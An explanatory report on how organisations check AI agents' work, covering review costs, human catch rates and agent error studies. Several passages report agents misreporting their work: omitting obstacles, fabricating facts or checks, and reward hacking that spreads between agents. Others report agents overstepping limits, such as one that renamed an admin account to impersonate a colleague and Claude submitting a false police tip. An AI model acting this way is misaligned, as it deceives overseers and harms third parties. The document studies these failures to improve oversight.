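# Checking the work of AI agents, and how to reduce human review safely

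## What checking agent work involves and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human input, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser, a command line or a company database. Businesses use agents to write software, analyse data, prepare contracts and draft reports, and the agents often produce more work than the people responsible for it can read. Checking agent work means finding out whether the results are right and whether the agent did anything it should not have done along the way.

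Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People mostly decided what to do, and the agent decided how to do it. This division creates a need for checking, because the person who asked for the work did not choose the steps and may not know what they were.

For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix an online shop's checkout, which sometimes applies a discount code twice. The agent reads the customer's complaint, searches the code, finds the function that computes the total, changes six lines, runs the shop's automated tests and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The developer now has the six changed lines and the agent's account of them. The software that runs the agent also automatically records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output, and the edits in order.

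Agents can leave very detailed records of their work. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. They left a transcript for every feature and every review, a start and end time for each tool call, and a log of the code changes. Another agent could use these records to assign every second of the night to an activity, though it estimated that it had misclassified about a tenth of the time.

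The report and the record can both be accurate without showing that the work is correct. In the shop example, "all tests pass" may be true even though no test covers a double discount. Someone has to notice the missing test without any hint from the agent's message.

The fix also affects work beyond the six lines. A second agent may build a refund feature on the changed function, and the finance team may use it to get monthly totals. *Downstream work* means what an agent produces after being given a task, and whatever people or other agents build on it. An error in the fix does little harm on the first afternoon, but a month later, correcting it may also mean correcting refunds and accounts.

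### Kinds of check, and when they happen

*Monitoring* is watching what an agent does while it works, or reading its record soon after. A person monitoring the checkout fix would see if the agent opened the customer database or deleted a test that kept failing. *Verification* checks whether a particular result is correct, for instance by entering a discount code in the new checkout and comparing the total with a hand calculation. An *audit* examines a sample of finished work, often work that people accepted weeks ago, to learn how good the work and the checking are.

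People can easily do one of these and believe they have done another. An agent can behave properly throughout and still get the arithmetic wrong, so clean monitoring does not verify the fix. An agent can also produce a correct fix after copying customer records somewhere it shouldn't have, which verifying the total would not reveal. An audit of fifty old fixes comes too late to stop errors in them from reaching customers, but it is the only one of the three that estimates how many errors the shop's reviewers miss.

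The timing of a check also matters. A check before an action leaves the agent idle until somebody approves, but it makes sense when the action is hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting data or emailing a customer. A check during the task can stop an agent before it spends hours going in the wrong direction. A check afterwards delays nobody and lets the reviewer examine a finished result, but other work may already depend on that result.

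An *oversight policy* is the rule that says which cases or actions a person must see, and *escalation* is passing a case from automatic handling to a person. An *AI reviewer*, an AI system that judges another AI system's work, may do some of the checking. AI reviewers did almost all the checking during Blahunka's night, and no step in the routine required a person. A Claude session acting as manager approved each plan before the building agent started. Two AI reviewers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then examined each change at the same time, the building agent fixed what they found, and the manager merged the feature.

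### Counting what gets through

The *catch rate* of a check is the share of real errors that it finds. An *escaped error* is one that passes every check and reaches use. A *false alarm* is correct work that a check rejects or flags. The *review burden* is the human time that goes into checking, or the share of cases a person must look at. The number of escaped errors follows from three quantities:

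escaped errors = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 10,000 outputs a month, such as code changes, contract summaries and processed invoices. Three per cent contain a serious error, and a person needs 12 minutes to review each output. Reviewing everything takes 2,000 hours a month, which is the full working time of about twelve or thirteen people. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 300 serious errors, 120 get through. The 60% is an assumption; measured human catch rates vary a good deal with the task and the conditions of review.

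The organisation spends about 11 hours of reading for each error it catches, and the error rate in the work it accepts falls from 3% to roughly 1.2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. It probably isn't for misfiled expense claims. For drug doses, 120 missed errors a month would be intolerable, so even full human review, the most expensive policy, would not be enough.

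False alarms also add work. If the reviewers reject 5% of the 9,700 correct outputs, they raise 485 false alarms alongside the 180 real catches, so nearly three in four rejections send someone to repair work that was fine.

Better agents do not necessarily reduce the burden of review. If the error rate falls from 3% to 1% and the organisation responds, as organisations tend to, by giving its agents three times as much work, there are still 300 errors among 30,000 outputs. At the same catch rate, 120 still escape. Full review now takes 6,000 hours, or 33 hours of reading for each error caught. The reviewers' job also becomes duller, because only one output in a hundred contains an error.

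The formula is simple, but two of its three inputs are hard to measure. The organisation's review log would show the 180 errors that review caught in 10,000 outputs but not the 120 it missed, so a manager might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agents have an error rate of 1.8%. Some of the missed errors are *silent defects*, which produce no visible sign of failure, such as a crash or a failed test, and may never be found. An organisation can estimate the catch rate by using *seeded errors*, which are inserted on purpose to measure how many a check finds. The formula also treats all serious errors as equally bad and equally easy to catch, although they differ in both respects. It helps keep the quantities separate, but it gives a poor forecast if its inputs are guesses.

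### The burden inside one company

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how this works in practice, based on its own operations. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's agent logs, output records, staff surveys and calendars. It reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Agents' hours had first exceeded employees' hours only in March, according to *Fortune*'s account of the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

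PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary of the study, explains how the six-to-one ratio is calculated. Agent hours come only from sessions that an employee started, which excludes agents that run on a schedule. They include the hours of all the helper agents that a session launches, so a single request can log several agent hours in one hour of clock time. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. The ratio gives a fair indication of how quickly agent activity has grown, but it is a poor measure of how much there is to check.

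Reading time is a closer measure of the work of checking. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives estimated reading times by department for the text that agents produced in a week. The study converted this text into words at 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models handle text) and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
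|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read without sleeping would get through about 40% of the output. For non-technical staff as a whole, Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading the output would take half the work week. These estimates are too high in one respect, because much of what an agent writes is passing commentary and nobody needs to read every word. But they also assume a speed of 250 words a minute, which is realistic for following prose but much too fast for checking a contract clause against the negotiated terms, or a code change against the rest of the program. Even with any plausible correction, engineers could not read everything, so any checking they do must be selective.

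The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. One engineer compared the experience to minding children, where the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one with a cut finger. The 80% figure has attracted the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. It shows that people set the pace of these sessions, but it doesn't measure how many hours they spend checking, because a session can sit idle while its owner carefully reviews the last result or is at lunch. An idle agent also costs very little, and Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

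Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which is managing agents rather than doing the task itself. They write standing instructions, plan runs that involve several agents, build dashboards, and set one agent to review another. The share of interactive sessions that went to meta-work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026 (Fortin, 2026, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*). In the infrastructure group it reached 29%. These shares are approximate because an automatic classifier produced them from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work also includes more than checking. Still, an organisation that counts only the minutes its reviewers spend reading will miss the cost of building and maintaining the arrangements that let them read less.

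Anthropic's findings may not apply to other organisations. Its logs follow the same employees over time and record what they did, whereas most research on AI at work relies on what people say they did. But Anthropic sells the product it is studying, and it released totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year, and its staff get new models early and feel pressure to use them for everything, so a hospital or an insurer should not expect the same ratios. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 other companies and found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it, which suggests that the shift in work is not unique to Anthropic. However, those companies are all Claude customers, and interviews are weaker evidence than logs.

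The larger gap is that the study has no count of escaped errors. It does compare code written by agents and by people in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and PyTorchKR reports no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reverted it. This is mildly reassuring, but engineers revert a change after noticing something wrong with it, so the comparison can miss defects that no one has noticed. People's code also has errors, and finding equal rates doesn't show how high either rate is.

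### Cheap production, expensive checking

Christian Catalini, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the pattern is general. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the spread of agents by comparing two costs. The cost of automating a task falls steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human experience and on human time, which does not get cheaper. The "measurability gap" is the paper's term for the difference between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify.

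Delegation works well when a task is easy to automate and its output is easy to check. This fits how people first took up AI, for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, one said that Claude was superb wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Models were much weaker then, and that limit has certainly moved since, but it still depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work.

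Catalini argues that the problem arises with tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys agents on these tasks without checking their work keeps the savings, while customers and others who rely on the output bear much of the risk. Competitors then face pressure to do the same. Measured output rises, and the unverified part of it accumulates like a debt.

According to Claude Code Docs' *Manage costs effectively*, companies pay on average about $13 per developer for each day of using the agent. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60, a single 12-minute review costs $12, nearly as much as a day of the agent's work, and the month of full review in the example comes to $120,000. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an agent prepares loan documents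 in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. He warns that firms have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of capable checkers may shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks for some years, and agents take over those tasks first. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, which is consistent with this concern. No one will know for years whether a shortage of experienced reviewers follows.

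AI can also reduce the time a reviewer needs to check each output. Blahunka's agents had to supply a screen recording of every new feature working, which a person can watch much faster than they can work out the same behaviour from code. Sometimes a program can take over the measurement. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in which Claude built the benchmarks and the team shipped 3,000 changes behind automatic guardrails. At 12 minutes each, human review of those changes would have taken 600 hours, more than seven people's full time for the fortnight.

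Catalini and colleagues accept part of this. Their remedies include tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can take in quickly, and simulated practice that trains new experts faster. But they distrust using one AI system to check another. If the agent and its reviewer learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, and the reviewer will then approve the errors the agent is prone to make.

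That objection applies much less to a direct measurement than to an AI reviewer's opinion. The speed sprint worked because page load time is a number that can be measured without relying on a model's judgement. Plenty of agent work has no such number, such as whether a contract summary left out the clause that mattered or whether a market analysis asked the right question. Catalini's model assumes that human verification stays expensive and derives the consequences. An organisation can't use it to work out what share of its own 10,000 outputs a machine could check reliably, and the cost of checking depends mostly on that share.

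## Errors that agents make and do not report

The 3% error rate in the monthly example was an assumption, and current agents do far better on some tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. People still need to check agents' work because equally capable models make serious mistakes in ordinary office work, and their reports may give no sign of these mistakes.

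### Wrong results that look finished

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could do its employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results on the criteria it would use to judge an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to the model.

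The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have earned their points on the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. If employees had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. So a manager can't tell from a benchmark ranking how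 much checking a model's work will need.

In one of the October mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other AI models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake would be easy to miss because the 22% was accurate, and anyone who repeated the experiment with the same settings would probably have got a similar figure. To catch it, a reviewer had to ask why the runs had failed and know that a low limit could be the cause.

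In the November research tasks, models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. They preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if they are used as reviewers.

Epoch's results come from a few tasks at one organisation, which also set the standard and graded the work. Testing a model on a single attempt without feedback understates what it can do with a person guiding it, but is a fair test of work that people hand over completely. The scores are also not error rates, because models lose points both for flaws that are easy to see, such as a cluttered chart, and for false findings, which a reader may miss.

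### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

An AI agent that can't find a file may finish the task without mentioning it, whereas a colleague would usually ask for the file. More of the work that people used to give colleagues now goes to AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, 20% said that AI handled at least one task they had previously given to a coworker or contractor.

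OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in its own simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A new model can therefore behave better overall while its reports become less complete.

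Suppose the online shop asks an agent to load this month's discount codes from a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet isn't there. The agent finds last month's codes in an old file, loads those and reports that the discounts are live. The codes work at the checkout and the shop's tests pass. The reviewer has no reason to look for the spreadsheet unless the agent says it was missing or the reviewer compares the report with the record of files the agent opened.

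Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that runs the same models in its own software would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a related complaint from some early testers of GPT-6.2, who saw the models declare tasks complete too early or get stuck in unproductive loops, despite strong benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed late improvements to the models. It is also impossible to tell from such impressions how common the problem is.

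Agents sometimes fill in missing information with fabrications or placeholders. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 25 of them, the failure began with a fabrication, such as stating a fact that no agent had looked up or reporting a check that no agent had carried out. Sometimes an agent gave a tool a placeholder, such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file path, and the tool reported success.

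The software around an agent can also hide an obstacle. The same researchers scanned 58 failed runs of the agent system Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who compiled the dataset had blamed some other agent for 21 of the 25 failures.

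*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. It cites agents that invent tools, misstate what a tool returned or write reports that conceal failures. Because it is a position paper that collects other researchers' findings, it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. It still supports the practical rule that when an agent reports a task as done, reviewers should check that claim against the record of what the agent did.

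### Actions that nobody asked for

Agents may also try to get around obstacles. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Checking only whether the server was running would not have revealed the renamed account.

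Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken similar unintended actions on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

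In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable" (*Fortune*, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026; *The Business Times*, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, October 2026).

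These incidents don't give a failure rate for ordinary business use, since evaluations often put models in unusual situations on purpose. The delay is still informative because Anthropic builds the model, studies this kind of behaviour and has good reason to look for it. A company with less expertise could easily take longer to notice an action unrelated to the result it asked for.

Newer models do much better on at least one test of this behaviour. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured whether they stayed within their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a perfect score on a test can't establish that the true rate is zero. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, for example, could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

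### How an early error spreads

Long tasks give agents more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has a 1% chance of an error that nobody notices, and the final result depends on every step. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one error is just over 39%. With 200 steps, it rises to 87%. To keep the risk below 5% over 50 steps, the error rate per step would have to be about one in a thousand.

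This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors occur independently and that any error spoils the result. Real errors tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks had a 2% error rate per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 32% of tasks would contain an error. Many errors are also harmless, such as a search that finds nothing and leads the agent to try another.

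Recovery makes a bigger difference. If the agent later notices and fully repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance that at least one error remains after 50 steps falls from just over 39% to about 10%. A full repair includes everything the agent built on the error. For example, if the agent used a wrong price in three invoices, it has to correct the invoices as well as its notes.

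Wang and colleagues distinguish several ways in which errors persist or spread. The table gives examples from the online shop and the number of failed runs in which each pattern appeared. A run could show more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Example in an online shop | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | The agent converts 50 prices one by one, with a chance of error each time | 38 |
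| Contamination | It wrongly notes that prices exclude tax, and later steps rely on the note | 74 |
| Drift | A small fix to the discount code gradually becomes a redesign of the pricing system | 36 |
| Cascade | Wrong totals lead to wrong refunds, which lead to wrong accounts | 23 |
| External effects | Customers receive the wrong refunds | 0 |

Contamination was by far the most common. It can also make the 39% figure understate the damage, because one wrong assumption may affect dozens of later steps that the agent carries out correctly. In the runs where the researchers could measure when the first error occurred, it typically came 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 of 50. The visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. In 37 of 88 runs, the error began before the step that human annotators had identified as the decisive mistake.

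In 68 of the 95 runs, agents had evidence in the record that contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In the failed runs that the researchers studied, when agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or made a new plan, and no response completely removed the original error. Because the researchers left out every run in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded, their data can show why recovery fails but not how often it works.

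In a typical failed recovery, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Restoring a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. A reviewer who finds a wrong number in a final report should therefore look for the assumption that produced it and for other work that used that assumption.

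The study has other weaknesses. An AI model, Claude, analysed the runs, and nobody has yet checked how far people would agree with its judgements. In the runs where a person had labelled the step where the error began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The two collections of runs came out in 2025, so today's agents may recover more often. Almost all the runs took place in closed test environments, which is why the table shows no external effects. Such effects do happen, as the police tip shows, and restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have withdrawn the tip.

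### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up errors from the example of other agents. Sumer Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without achieving its purpose, for instance by changing a test so that broken code passes. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. He registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select only the striking results.

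Some agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Some of that gap could come from agents influencing their neighbours rather than being influenced by them, so the 94% result is clearer evidence of cause and effect.

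This is a problem for an organisation that tests each agent separately before putting it in a team. Suppose the team has 256 agents and a quarter of them have a cheating neighbour. At Vaid's rates, about 32 agents (12.5%) would cheat. If the organisation applied the 2% rate to the whole team, it would expect about five.

Rejecting a fraudulent result keeps it from reaching customers, but other agents that saw it can still copy the method. A reviewer who finds one case therefore needs to check which agents had access to it and look at their later work, including work on different tasks. An organisation could also limit what agents see of one another's work, though it would lose some of the benefit of having them work together.

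Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread quickly among agents under conditions a researcher set up. A company can't use them to predict how often its own agents will start cheating, and an organisation whose agents work alone has much less reason to worry about cheating spreading.

### When checking wastes effort

There is a good case that people check agents' work too much. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat professionals on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance work. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Mantell and Stewart found that the leading models were strongest on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is a large part of what businesses give them.

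Epoch has already reduced its checking of basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates the step. That success rate is good enough because a person can spot a bad chart in seconds, but it would be too low for a step whose errors stay hidden until someone relies on the result.

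Full review of very reliable work can be expensive for each error it catches. Suppose that only 0.1% of the 10,000 monthly outputs in the earlier example contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find six of the ten. The month's review still costs $120,000, or $20,000 for each error caught. Unless a typical error would cost more than $20,000, the organisation would do better to accept the errors or find a cheaper check.

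It is hard to know that the error rate really is 0.1%. An organisation that sees few complaints may have excellent agents, or agents that load last month's discount codes and report success. A model's general reputation isn't enough evidence either, as the 17-point gap between two equally ranked models at Epoch shows, so the organisation has to measure errors on its own tasks.

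## How well people catch errors in agent work, and what helps them

Most organisations that use agents rely on people to find the agents' mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. In recent experiments, people checking AI work often found about half of the errors or fewer, and many felt sure that the faulty work was right. Anyone judging a proposal to cut human review should therefore compare it with what reviewers actually catch.

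### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch silent defects in an agent's code. Each of 36 participants did six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and failed the checks in two, where a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

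In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. At that rate, reviewers in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a month would miss about 180 of the 300 serious errors, compared with 120 at a 60% catch rate.

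Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no measurable effect, so a company shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users are its best reviewers.

The catch rate also depended heavily on the error. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. An organisation whose agents mostly make errors like the timetable one would catch far fewer than 39% of them.

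The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced a result that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant | 5 |
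| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the misses came from extra checks that could not have revealed the problem, and few came from skipping the review. One participant pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to take care of unusual cases. But another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tested this, and saw the code fail.

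People usually didn't realize when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

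Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could easily reward the less effective ones.

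A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

The study used small tasks, planted errors and mostly intermediate programmers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more effort. Professional reviewers who know their own code and are responsible for it may do better. But they also face much larger changes, and errors are far rarer, which makes it harder to stay alert. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a defect, compared with 3% of outputs in the monthly example.

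Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar weakness in a narrower task, judging assertions written by an LLM. An assertion is a statement that should hold at some point in a program, such as "the total is never negative". The 86 Python programmers in the experiment recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

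The 74% also matters because, if the other 26% were false alarms, reviewers who performed like this on the 10,000 monthly outputs would reject about 2,500 correct ones while catching 147 errors. Real reviewers would soon learn that most outputs are fine and reject fewer, but they would then probably miss more errors.

### Reading the agent's steps

A reviewer who can't judge a result directly may try to follow how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

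In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes. The last task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

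In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its record that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. Checking an agent's final report against its record works only if the record shows what happened. Here, that part of the record was the agent's own description, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

Participants also found the records long and repetitive. Across the 96 web tasks studied in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), agents took about 12 steps on average, of which only three contained evidence for checking the answer. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and abandoned searches.

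Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three shorter displays, which they made by hand. Participants used them to judge finished answers and still had access to the full record.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
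| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments suggest another reason the flowchart did badly, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a misread price, and a summary of the steps usually won't show that mistake.

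For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful improvement in a study this small. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer, while users of the ordinary display rejected two.

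When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have made the difference between the displays look smaller.

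### What happens when people edit good drafts

Reviewers often rewrite work as well as accepting or rejecting it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by the Yale economist Ali Merali (2025), raises the possibility that rewriting makes good work worse. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

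For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the graders mark answers that the models produced alone. Their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged over 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, while those with AI averaged about 4.35, with no detectable difference between the models they used.

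People improved on the weaker models' answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7. With the strongest models, they handed in work that scored well below what the model produced alone. Merali interprets this to mean that people can improve drafts that are slightly better than their own work, but pull much better drafts down towards their own level.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not compare the same draft before and after a person edited it. The models' own answers came from separate runs. Some participants may have given the model poor instructions, used it for only part of the task or written most of the answer themselves. Participants rated their use of the model at only 3.6 out of 5. Any of these would lower the grade even if no one made a good draft worse.

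The flat result is also less certain than it looks, because the study could have missed a modest effect, especially with its participants spread over 13 models. Merali's earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), tested 300 professional translators. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the model's computing power, so people don't always cancel out the gains from better models.

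Nobody in the later experiment had the job of finding errors in finished work, so it doesn't measure what share of errors people catch. It also can't show that removing the reviewer would be safe. A report may deserve 6 out of 7 and still contain a wrong figure that costs a client a lot of money, and that error would barely lower the average grade.

The results are a reason for organisations to question whether a person should rework every draft. A company could keep both the agent's original and the edited version, and ask someone to grade them without knowing which is which. If the originals score higher, reviewers could mark specific errors and leave the rest alone.

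### How attention and skill fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. The system also leaves them the rare, difficult cases.

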